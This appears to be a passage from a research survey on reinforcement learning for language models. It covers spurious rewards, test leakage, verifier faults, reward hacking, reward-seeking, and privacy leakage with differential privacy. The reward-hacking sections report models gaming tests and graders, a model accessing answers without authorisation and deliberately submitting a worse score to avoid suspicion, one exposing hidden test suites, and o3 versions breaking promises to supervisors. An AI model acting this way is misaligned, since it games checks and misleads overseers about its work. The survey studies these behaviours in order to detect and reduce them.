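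The pretrained model already knew every rule, and with unlimited space it might have solved the hard problems step by step. Training added a way of combining the rules. It seems reasonable to call that a new ability, since people also learn much of mathematics by combining several familiar steps into one. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B on the task of simplifying logic circuits, so the effect isn't limited to toy models.

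Results for models that use software tools are less clear. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), a model given 64 attempts at each comparison question could solve five after training that it could not solve before, and could no longer solve one that it had. On maths problems, which the training did not include, the same model gained three and lost three, so the five-to-one difference is not far beyond what chance might produce.

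These experiments suggest that short training on familiar problems mostly brings out solutions the model could already produce. Longer training, or training on problems the model usually fails, can combine its existing skills into new procedures. The practical value of training doesn't depend entirely on which of these happens. If training raises a proof's probability from one in a billion to one in ten, the base model could technically produce the proof, but nobody could have obtained it in practice.

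### Proofs of open problems

AI systems solved several open mathematical problems in 2026. Nobody had published a solution to copy, so these proofs show ability beyond known human solutions. They don't show where that ability came from. A model could have combined techniques from human papers in its pretraining data, learned new ones through reinforcement learning, or found the proof through a long search after training.

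A researcher would need the base model, the training problems and rewards, and the number of failed attempts to tell whether training added an ability or brought out one that was already there. Outsiders can study the finished proofs from the leading closed models but cannot run the base models. OpenAI's public summary for GPT-6 Astra describes the training text only in broad terms. Google DeepMind described AlphaProof's reward and training problems in much more detail, but AlphaProof's best-known results were on Olympiad problems that people could already solve.

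### Random and wrong rewards

If training only brings out what a model already favours, the reward may not need to be right. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They used GRPO with five different rewards and measured the gain on MATH-500, where the model started at 49.4%:

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The true answer | 29.1 |
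| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain from true answers. On AIME 2024, they added about 10 points, compared with 15 for true answers. The AIME 2025 questions appeared after the model's training data ended. On that test, true answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed level or got worse when trained with random or wrong rewards.

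Part of the explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math already wrote Python code in 65% of its answers and predicted the output itself, since it had no way to run the code. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code above 90%. Shao's team got much of the same gain without training by making the model start each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its accuracy to 64.4%. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%.

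The increase in code under random rewards is harder to explain, because rewarded answers are no more likely to contain code than punished ones and the effects should cancel on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the increase to GRPO's limit on how far one batch can change the model. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise only to 0.6 before the limit applies. For a token at 0.85, the limit would be 1.02, and since no probability can exceed 1, the limit never stops it from rising. Random rewards may therefore favour what the model already does most often. Runs without the limit did not reproduce the steady gain, though their results varied a lot with the random seed.

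Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculate that the limit's effect is too small to provide a useful learning signal, and they report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too. They argue that random rewards do less harm to a strong model because it writes fewer wrong answers for them to reinforce. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, leaves the question open because the experiments used different models, prompts and limits.

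### Leaked test questions

Another explanation is that Qwen had seen the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each question and checked how often they reproduced the rest word for word:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
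| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 questions, so its training data probably included many of them. This fits Shao's results, in which random rewards helped on the older tests but did little on AIME 2025.

Wu's team then wrote a program to generate arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Their reward gave partial credit for close answers, because the exact answers were long decimals. Training with correct rewards improved Qwen steadily, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding the worst answers quickly ruined its performance. With correct rewards, Qwen's average score passed the best of 16 attempts by the original model, which is some evidence for a new ability, although 16 is a small number of attempts. Llama's average score did not pass the original Llama's best of 16.

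However, leakage can't explain all the gains from random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also found gains on newly generated problems. The study used OLMo-2, whose intermediate versions are public. It compared a version from the end of pretraining with one from shortly afterwards, when the developers had begun adding selected, higher-quality text to the training data. Both versions were trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the later version had written the answers, the earlier version gained an average of 2.9 points and the later version gained 13.7.

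In another test, Mao's team replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. In the best of 32 runs, the model's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. The model must already have had most of the skill, since neither the questions nor the rewards contained any mathematics. Reporting the best run makes the effect look more dependable than it is, because finding that run requires a test with known answers.

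### Testing a claim of zero data

Much of the evidence for learning without labels comes from Qwen models. In Shao's comparison, rewarding the most common answer raised scores by only 5.7 points more than assigning rewards at random. A 20-point gain on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B therefore does not show that the reward taught the model anything. When Shao's team tried TTRL on models from several families, it worked consistently on Qwen but did not improve most of the others. Absolute Zero's smaller improvement on Llama fits this pattern, though Llama's weaker starting performance may also explain it.

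This doesn't make the methods useless. Bringing out a hidden skill without paying for labels is valuable, and a developer may not care where the skill came from. But a claim that a model taught itself something new needs stronger evidence:

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Several model families | The reward amplifies a habit peculiar to one family |
| Questions newer than the training data, or newly generated | The model remembers the test |
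| Random rewards with otherwise identical training | Any reward would have worked |
| The base model's best prompt and answer format | The model only learned how to respond |
| Equal numbers of attempts at large k | Training made existing solutions more frequent |

Prompts can matter as much as training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by Shao's team, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4%. Wu and colleagues found that the same model scored higher without the official chat template even before reinforcement learning, and that much of its apparent gain from that training only made up the difference. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least outscore its base model when the base model is given a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training.

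Removing test questions from a reinforcement learning dataset helps but is not enough. In *What Should We Remove?*, Xin (2026) audited 16 open maths datasets containing about 1.67 million items and found that one existing filtering method caught 98.2% of the known overlaps in its test sample. But nobody outside the company that built a base model can apply such a filter to its pretraining data if that data is secret. According to *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026), the developers of Olmo 3, whose data is public, also used random rewards to look for leakage.

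New questions are scarce. AIME 2025 has only 30, so each is worth 3.3 points, and a gain of 4.5 points is little more than one extra problem. Researchers can generate thousands of problems, but these cover a narrower range of skills. For the test at large k, they should also run the base model twice and count how many problems switch between "solved" and "unsolved" by chance. Only a net gain larger than that number, with sound reasoning behind the new answers, would show that training had extended what the model can do.

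## How models exploit automatic rewards

A program or an AI judge usually checks only what its developers specified, so it can miss faults that a person reading the answer might notice. A model can therefore earn full marks for work its developers did not want, which researchers call reward hacking. If training relies entirely on automatic scores, this can happen without anyone noticing.

RLHF is also vulnerable to reward hacking, because a reward model scores the answers during training. But developers can collect new human comparisons of the current model's answers and retrain the reward model on them. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual defence, although each round requires more labour and another training run.

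### Three kinds of fault

Some verifiers reject correct answers, some accept wrong ones, and some check accurately for the wrong thing.

Programs that compare maths answers with a reference err mostly by rejecting correct answers, according to *Checking the Checkers*, which reviews 58 studies. For example, a program may not recognise that "1/2" and "0.5" are equal. In one audit, four set-ups of common checking software accepted between 54% and 95% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference but written differently. On general science questions, rule-based programs rejected 42% to 65% of correct answers.

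Code tests and AI judges can accept wrong answers. On 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, an attacker that kept trying found a repair that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Some AI judges approve responses that contain only a symbol or a stock opening phrase. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these responses and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%.

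A verifier with no bugs can also reward the wrong thing. In one logic benchmark, a model has to find a general rule that explains some labelled examples, but the verifier checks only whether the answer gives the right labels. Models trained on this reward often listed the labels one by one instead of finding a rule, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. The same problem arises when a statement is mistranslated into Lean and the model is rewarded for a valid proof of it.

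### A program that passes its tests

Suppose a model has to write a program that determines whether a year is a leap year. In the modern calendar, a leap year is divisible by 4, but years divisible by 100 count only if they are also divisible by 400. The tests cover 2000 and 2024, which are leap years, and 2023, which isn't. The model writes eight programs:

| Number of programs | What they do | Pass the tests? | Examples of mistakes |
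|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Apply the full rule | Yes | None |
| 3 | Check only whether the year is divisible by 4 | Yes | 1900, 2100 |
| 1 | Look up the three tested years and answer "no" for all others | Yes | 1996, 2028 |
| 2 | Crash | No | All years |

Six of the eight programs pass, so the average reward is 0.75. GRPO gives each passing program an advantage of +0.58 and each crashing one −1.73. Training therefore makes the four wrong programs that pass more probable, along with the two correct ones.

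Adding 1900 to the tests would catch the three programs that use the simplified rule, but not the lookup program, which answers "no" and happens to be right. A test of 1996 would catch that one, as long as the model had not seen the test in advance. With both years added, only the correct programs would pass, and the others would get an advantage of −0.58.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse how such errors develop during training. They call the share of answers that the verifier accepts p, and the share of accepted answers that are wrong q. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, the share of all answers that are correct is p(1 − q). In the leap-year example, p is 0.75 and q is 4/6, so 25% of the programs are correct. If the model later passes the tests every time but uses the full rule in only one program out of eight, the average reward has risen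 from 0.75 to 1 while the share of correct programs has halved. Correctness falls whenever

p · (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of change of p)

The left side is the loss from the shift towards wrong answers, and the right side is the gain from accepting more answers. The problem can compound, because a model that produces more accepted errors also trains on more of them.

Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can detect the problem from the training record alone. In the older Julian calendar, every year divisible by 4 was a leap year, so the simplified rule would be correct and the full rule wrong. The prompts, programs and test results would be identical whichever calendar the user had in mind. A person who knows which calendar the user meant can detect the reward hacking immediately, but that knowledge has to come from outside the verifier.

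### Random errors and errors a model can learn

Suppose a verifier makes its errors at random, accepting a share FP of wrong answers and rejecting a share FN of correct ones. The strength of the training signal then depends on

J = 1 − FP − FN

With a false positive rate (FP) of 10% and a false negative rate (FN) of 30%, wrong answers earn the reward 10% of the time and correct answers 70% of the time. The difference between these two reward rates, called J, is 0.6. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that when J is above zero, errors slow learning but don't prevent it. At zero, the rewards carry no information about correctness, and below zero, training makes the model worse. In the paper's experiments on programming tasks with artificial errors, the boundary between improvement and decline was also at zero.

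*Checking the Checkers* gives error rates for three kinds of verifier on maths. The last column follows from the other two.

| Verifier | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program with fixed rules | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Language model as judge | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |

The reward model's figures come from a different set of answers, some deliberately corrupted, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others. But J is well above zero in every row, and random errors at these rates should do little lasting harm.

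*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports similar tolerance in programming. The best average test score during training was 0.892 when the verifier rejected 5% of correct answers and accepted 5% of wrong ones. The score was 0.896 when the verifier rejected half the correct answers, and 0.878 when it accepted half the wrong ones. The score fell to 0.781 when the verifier did both, which makes J zero. All of these runs used the same random seed, so small differences between them mean little.

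In another experiment, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when 40% of the questions had their rewards reversed, compared with 75.9% when none did. This is limited evidence that training tolerates reward errors, because a related Qwen model improved greatly on the same test with purely random rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, even though J was still 0.4.

Errors that follow a pattern are much more dangerous than random ones, because a model can learn to trigger them. In one experiment on arithmetic, researchers planted a fault in the verifier that rewarded any answer containing a particular word. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound verifier. When a similar fault worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. A verifier's error rate at the start of training is therefore a poor predictor of how much harm it will do.

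Models also exploit faults that nobody planted. When one model trained against an AI judge, 94% of its outputs became the same stock opening phrase. With another judge, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly because the model learned to return empty answers. Some loopholes do less damage. In a study of coding tasks with incomplete tests, the training reward rose by 8.37 points more than it should have, but accuracy on separate tests hardly changed.

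Because of this danger, DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks and used them for R1's general behaviour only near the end of training. Starting late left less time for training to exploit faults in the reward models, though the faults remained.

### Judges that look reliable

A judge can agree with experts on nearly every answer and still be unsafe to train against. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is of a bad type that the judge overrates. If training multiplies the odds of such an answer by e^10, or about 22,000, its probability rises from 0.1% to about 96%. Experts who checked 200 typical answers before training would have had an 82% chance of seeing none of this type. This calculation uses the simplified account of training in Dandapanthula's paper, which assumes that training reaches its mathematical optimum.

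A judge's accuracy can also change as the model it judges improves. In *Checking the Checkers*, a verifier without access to reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. A stronger model's mistakes are harder to catch because they tend to look more plausible.

In *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, Lin (2026) found that training on a judge's scores could help on one task and do harm on another. Lin used Google's Gemini models to score answers to questions about images, then trained smaller models with DPO to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest. On MathVista, a maths benchmark, one model gained 9.6 points on the questions used in training and 8.0 on new ones. On MMMU, which covers many university subjects, accuracy rose by an average of 3.52 points on the training questions across six combinations of model and judge, but fell by 1.42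 on new ones.

A developer who looked only at the training questions would have seen steady improvement in both cases. The drop on MMMU was small, about three questions out of 200. The judge was only part of the problem, because training on the correct preferences raised accuracy on new questions by only 0.80 points.

### From reward hacking to reward-seeking

A reward-seeking model chooses its actions by considering what its grader is likely to reward. Reward hacking is a behavior rather than a way of making decisions, and *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives examples of each without the other. A simple game-playing program that steered a boat in circles to collect points was reward hacking, but it had no concept of reward. A chatbot would be reward-seeking without reward hacking if it noticed that it could cheat on a coding test but decided not to because a grader would probably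 catch it. It would behave as its developers want, but might cheat if it thought nobody was checking.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured reward-seeking by changing models' beliefs about their graders. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which OpenAI's grader rewards single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. If both copies write code with the quotation marks that the grader supposedly rewards, the model is putting the grader ahead of its developers.

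The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this test to four intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3. All four came from one reinforcement learning run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The models' preferences among the other three changed much less, so the models had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

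Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and then could not finish its task without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was the most honest of all when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so a developer who tested it only under those conditions would be badly misled. In both cases the invented documents also said OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded, so at 87% the model was usually acting against what it had learned its developers wanted.

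The trend was weaker on some coding tests, and it may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from before and after training with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. The o3 result therefore shows that reward-seeking can grow during reinforcement learning, but not that it always does.

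*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) offers a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose a model gets 1,000 updates spread evenly over 10 tasks. A trick that works on only one task can be reinforced by 100 of them, while working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced by all 1,000. With 100 tasks, the trick can be reinforced by only 10 updates.

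An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, similarly predicts that reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at first, provided that the training is varied enough. If so, the variety that developers often add to stop models from relying on narrow tricks could also encourage reward-seeking.

### Wider misbehaviour

Højmark and colleagues write that training a model on overt reward hacking increases misaligned behaviour on requests unlike those in training, citing a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, among others. Their explanation is that the model learns to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task.

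Their measurements fit this explanation. They tested a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one coding feature, it shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. A version of Kimi K2.5 with similar training shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. Both models were deliberately trained to cheat, so the results show what reward hacking can lead to, not how often ordinary training has that effect.

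Models from ordinary development also show signs of reward-seeking. Højmark's team describes a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

### What the remedies reduce

**Hidden and additional tests** catch programs that work only on the examples a model has seen. When researchers gave HumanEval, a coding benchmark, about 80 times as many tests, measured success rates fell by up to 19% to 29%. But new tests can also be wrong. In one study, a language model wrote extra tests to close loopholes, and 61.9% of them rejected the correct solution. Tests also have to stay hidden. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol built exploits into its intermediate submissions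 to reveal a hidden test suite.

**Several verifiers** help only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each accept 20% of wrong answers. If their errors are independent, a majority vote accepts only about 10% of wrong answers, and a unanimous vote accepts 0.8%. If they all make the same errors, both rules still accept 20%. Real judges share many of their errors. *Checking the Checkers* cites a finding that nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

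**Filtering by confidence** discards judgements that are more likely to be wrong. Lin kept a pair for training only if the judge was highly confident that the preferred answer was good. On MMMU, the average change on new questions went from a loss of 1.42 points without the filter to a gain of 0.98 with it, and filtered training beat unfiltered training in all six combinations. Keeping the pairs with the largest difference between the two scores worked less well, because the better of two answers can still be wrong. Filtering by confidence would not remove wrong judgements that the judge made with high confidence.

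Retraining the judge works better if experts label the answers where hidden faults are most likely to matter. To find these answers, Dandapanthula and colleagues use envelope sampling, which takes answers from a model optimised against the uncorrected judge and gives extra weight to rare ones. In experiments on clinical notes and on flattery, reward hacking persisted when experts labelled typical answers to revise the judge, but decreased when they labelled envelope samples.

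The advantage grows as bad answers become rarer. In the paper's simplified mathematical model, if bad answers are ten times rarer, experts need to label about ten times as many typical answers but no additional envelope samples. The theory assumes that the judge is already fairly close to the experts, which developers usually cannot confirm in advance.

**Audits** supply some of the outside information that a verifier lacks. Moya and colleagues have an auditor check whether some of the accepted answers are correct, then adjust each update to make accepted errors less probable and correct answers more probable. In their experiment with a language model, reward rose and correctness fell without the audits, and the correction reversed this. The correction must outweigh the verifier's reward for the errors. The auditor also has to know the correct answer, which is harder on more difficult tasks.

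**Inoculation prompting** tries to limit the wider misbehaviour rather than fix the verifier. During training, the developer tells the model that the exploit is acceptable, so using it no longer goes against instructions. Højmark and colleagues call this only a partial remedy, since models can still generalise in undesirable ways.

Better grading may not remove reward-seeking. If a model correctly predicts what its grader will reward, it will behave well whenever the grader is good, so training won't push it to change. If developers catch such a model misbehaving and train against it, the model may learn only that graders penalise that particular behaviour. Højmark's team recommends tracking reward-seeking throughout training, using tests in which what the grader rewards conflicts with what the developers want.

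## Whether personal data stays out

Automatic rewards keep out some personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, because they need fewer human ratings than RLHF and sometimes no requests from users. How much they keep out depends on where the data would have come from.

### Three sources of personal data

Crawled pretraining text contains names, email addresses and stories about people who may never have used a chatbot. Users' prompts can contain medical results, job applications or a colleague's messages. Companies also keep records about annotators, such as their pay, test results and judgements, and the judgements can reveal their opinions.

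| Method | Personal data in pretraining text | Users' prompts | Records about annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers checked by a program | Stays | Not needed if problems come from exams or contests | No raters needed |
| Voting and confidence | Stays | Needed if the questions come from users | No raters needed |
| Self-written problems | Stays | Not needed | No raters needed |
| AI judges | Stays | Often still used | Fewer raters, though many judges learned from human ratings |
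| Text written by a model | Stays, and can reappear in the new text | Depends on what the model learned from | Depends on what the model learned from |

Every method in the table starts from an ordinary base model, so none of them removes the personal data in the pretraining text. Pretraining only on the output of programs, as Cowsik's team did, would avoid personal data, but the model would learn no facts about the world. Self-play systems that read documents, such as SPICE and WIST, can add more personal data.

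DeepSeek-R1-Zero had little need for users' conversations. To make R1 helpful on general requests, however, DeepSeek relied partly on prompts from users who, according to the *DeepSeek-R1* paper, had consented to share their data. Using these prompts respects the users' choice, but a user who asks for help answering a sister's email also shares the sister's words, and she may not have agreed. R1 also depended on annotators and crawled web pages.

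### Memorised details become easier to extract

Training on harmless questions can make a model more likely to reveal personal data it memorised earlier. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, tested this with emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron that US regulators had made public. They picked 200 employees whose addresses could not be guessed from their names by a simple rule. They then trained three models with GRPO on 1,052 factual questions, such as when a celebrity was born. The training data contained no email addresses.

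| Model | Addresses recalled when given the name, before and after | Real addresses listed without being given a name, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% → 5.0% | 0 → 16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 5.0% → 13.5% | 5 → 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15.5% → 37.0% | 50 → 83 |

The models were not just guessing more. They never produced any of the 100 invented addresses the researchers used as a control, and 82% of the addresses DeepSeek-V3.1 listed were still real. DeepSeek-V3.1's refusal rate did not change either, so a developer who checked only refusals and general ability would have missed the problem. The result fits the evidence that reinforcement learning often brings out what a model already contains.

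However, the table shows each model at the point in training where it recalled the most addresses. The experiment also rewarded models for recalling facts, so training on maths problems might not have the same effect.

### Personal details in reasoning traces

A model can also repeat personal data from its prompt while it reasons. R1-Zero's rewards covered only the final answer and the format, so they did not discourage this. For R1, DeepSeek's safety reward model scored both the reasoning and the answer, while its helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary.

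Hiding the reasoning from users does not remove the risk. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) also treats anyone who later gains access to stored traces or logs as a possible attacker.

*Leaky Thoughts* (2025) examined 200 leaks of personal data, half in reasoning and half in final answers. In most of the reasoning leaks, the model wrote down a detail, such as the user's age, simply because the question had brought it up. The paper compares this to being told not to think of a pink elephant.

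*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) measured how often models revealed other people's records that they were supposed to keep confidential. Turning on Qwen3-8B's thinking mode reduced the leak rate in its final answers from 55% to 42%, but the rate was 65% when leaks in the reasoning were also counted. Olmo 3.1 32B Think rarely leaked records in its final answers, but half of its replies leaked them when the reasoning was included. Telling models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference.

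*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) found a similar pattern in models that combine pieces of information from several software tools. Across four models and 1,000 cases, reasoning lowered the leak rate in final answers from 89.4% to 81.4%, but some sensitive conclusions appeared only in the reasoning.

The leaked data comes from the prompt, not from training. It can still end up in a later model if a developer uses the traces as synthetic training data.

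### Detecting what a model trained on

A model can reveal that a record was in its training data without reproducing the record. Testing for this is called membership inference. Researchers usually evaluate a test by its AUC, the chance that the test scores a random training record higher than a random record from outside the training data. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

Tests for whether a problem was in the training data can also work on models trained with verifiable rewards, even though this training never teaches the model to copy a fixed answer. In *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after such training, measuring how much the success rate on each problem had changed and how far the answers had drifted. Their test reached an AUC of about 0.8. It worked less well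 on problems the model could already solve, and it needs the weights of both versions, which outsiders don't have for closed models.

In one experiment, *From Representation to Readout* (2026) marked 64 of the 640 training prompts for testing. Methods based on the probability of a known text could barely detect them, but the model's accuracy on those problems had risen to 17.0%, while its accuracy on 64 similar problems outside the training set had fallen to 8.8%. This is compatible with the result from Liu and Zhang's team, who also measured what the model could solve.

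For a published exam question, none of this matters much to privacy. It would matter if the problem described a patient.

### Marked records in synthetic text

Suppose a hospital trains a model on real letters and publishes only the synthetic letters the model writes. If one real letter opens with a common phrase and then mentions a beekeeper with a rare liver disease, the model may memorise the combination. When it later begins a new letter with the same phrase, it may repeat the patient's details.

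Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, tested how much synthetic text reveals by planting marked records, called canaries. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on film reviews or news articles, adding a random half of 1,000 canaries and repeating each one at least 12 times. The model then wrote a synthetic dataset as large as the original. The attacker saw only this dataset and counted how often each pair of neighbouring words occurred. From these counts, the attacker calculated how probable each canary was, and compared the result with the average from four similar datasets:

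score = probability from this dataset / average probability from the comparison datasets

A score well above 1 suggests that the canary was in the training data. When the canaries were ordinary reviews and articles, an attacker who saw only the published text reached an AUC of 0.74 for films and 0.68 for news. An attacker with access to the model itself reached 0.91 and 0.99. Publishing only the text therefore made canaries harder to detect, and a canary had to occur 8 to 16 times as often to be detected as easily.

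Very unusual canaries were easier to detect from the model itself but harder to detect from the text it generated, because the model rarely wrote anything like them. Canaries with an ordinary opening and an unusual ending, like the beekeeper's letter, raised the AUC for films to 0.76.

Searching for copied sentences would have missed these leaks, because the synthetic reviews almost never contained eight-word sequences from the canaries. On average, 4.9 of a planted canary's four-word sequences appeared somewhere in the reviews, compared with 4.1 for a canary that had not been planted.

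A few people can face a more serious risk than an AUC of 0.74 indicates. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of absent film reviews, the attack caught 10% of the planted ones. At that threshold, about 91% of flagged reviews would really be in the data if half of the candidates were, but only about 9% if one candidate in 100 was. The test deliberately favored the attacker, who had comparison datasets made from the same private data and was looking for planted reviews that had been repeated many times.

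### Differential privacy

Testing can reveal a leak but cannot rule out a better attack. Differential privacy provides a mathematical limit instead. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record, and let M be a training procedure that involves chance. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outcomes O,

Pr[ M(D) ∈ O ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ M(D′) ∈ O ] + δ

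A smaller ε gives stronger privacy, and δ is a small extra allowance. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e, or about 2.7. If a model trained without Maria's letter had a 1% chance of revealing her postcode, including the letter could raise that to at most about 2.7%. At ε = 8, the factor is about 2,981, so the guarantee allows the probability to rise from 1% to almost 100%, though real attacks may achieve far less.

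Developers usually achieve differential privacy during training by calculating each record's adjustment to the model's parameters, shrinking any adjustment that exceeds a limit, and adding random noise to the total. Anything made from the resulting model without using the private data again, including synthetic text, has the same privacy guarantee.

The differential privacy guarantee covers one record, but a person may appear in several. If three records mention Maria, the limit at ε = 2 on the factor by which her data can change the probability of any output rises from e² (about 7.4) to e⁶ (about 403).

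*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model with 1 billion parameters, pretrained with differential privacy at an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google took about a million training samples, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it continued with the next 50. Google found no memorisation, whereas every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy had memorised some text.

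Privacy greatly reduced accuracy. The last two rows of the table come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026). The paper measured the share of claims in model-written encyclopedia articles that the real articles supported.

| Test (%) | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B, not private | GPT-2 1.5B, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
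| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| ARC-E, easy science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Supported claims in articles on AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| Supported claims in articles on science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

Private fine-tuning also made synthetic articles less accurate. Ramesh's team trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on 20,355 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics that were mostly too recent for its pretraining data. After fine-tuning without differential privacy, 37.7% of the claims in the model's AI articles were supported. The figure fell to 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, slightly below the model's 32.9% before fine-tuning. When the model had failed to learn something, it made false statements rather than just leaving it out.

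Some loss of this kind is unavoidable, because the noise that hides rare facts about patients also hides rare facts about medicines. In a small experiment with invented facts, GPT-2 trained without noise learned facts that appeared once in each pass through the data. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below, even 60 appearances were not enough. Larger datasets make private training easier, so these numbers don't apply directly to a large model.

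Reinforcement learning may lose less performance under differential privacy, because the model can learn a general skill without remembering any particular problem. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026) adapted GRPO so that all the answers to one problem count as a single record. At ε = 8, a model with 1.5 billion parameters kept 85% of the usual gain on MATH and 90% on GSM8K, but only 45% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. The gains on maths were small to begin with, at about 3 points over a control run without the reward signal. The privacy guarantee covers only the problems used in reinforcement learning. Google's VaultGemma team warns that calling a model private after fine-tuning can create a false sense of security if its pretraining was not private.

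### When European law treats a model as anonymous

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous data, so developers have a strong reason to claim their data is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, set out its current view in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026). The board invited comments on the draft until 30 October, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

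Under the draft, data is anonymous if the chance of identifying anyone from it is insignificant, taking into account the means that people are reasonably likely to use. The chance does not have to be zero. It can also depend on who holds the data, so the same dataset may be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, as Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains. The board proposes three criteria:

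- **No record isolation:** the data contains no combination of details unique to one person.
- **No linkage:** nobody can match a record with other data about the same person.
- **No inference:** nobody can use the data to learn something specific and meaningful about a person that general knowledge would not reveal.

Data that meets all three is safely anonymous. If it fails one, the organisation has to investigate further before deciding.

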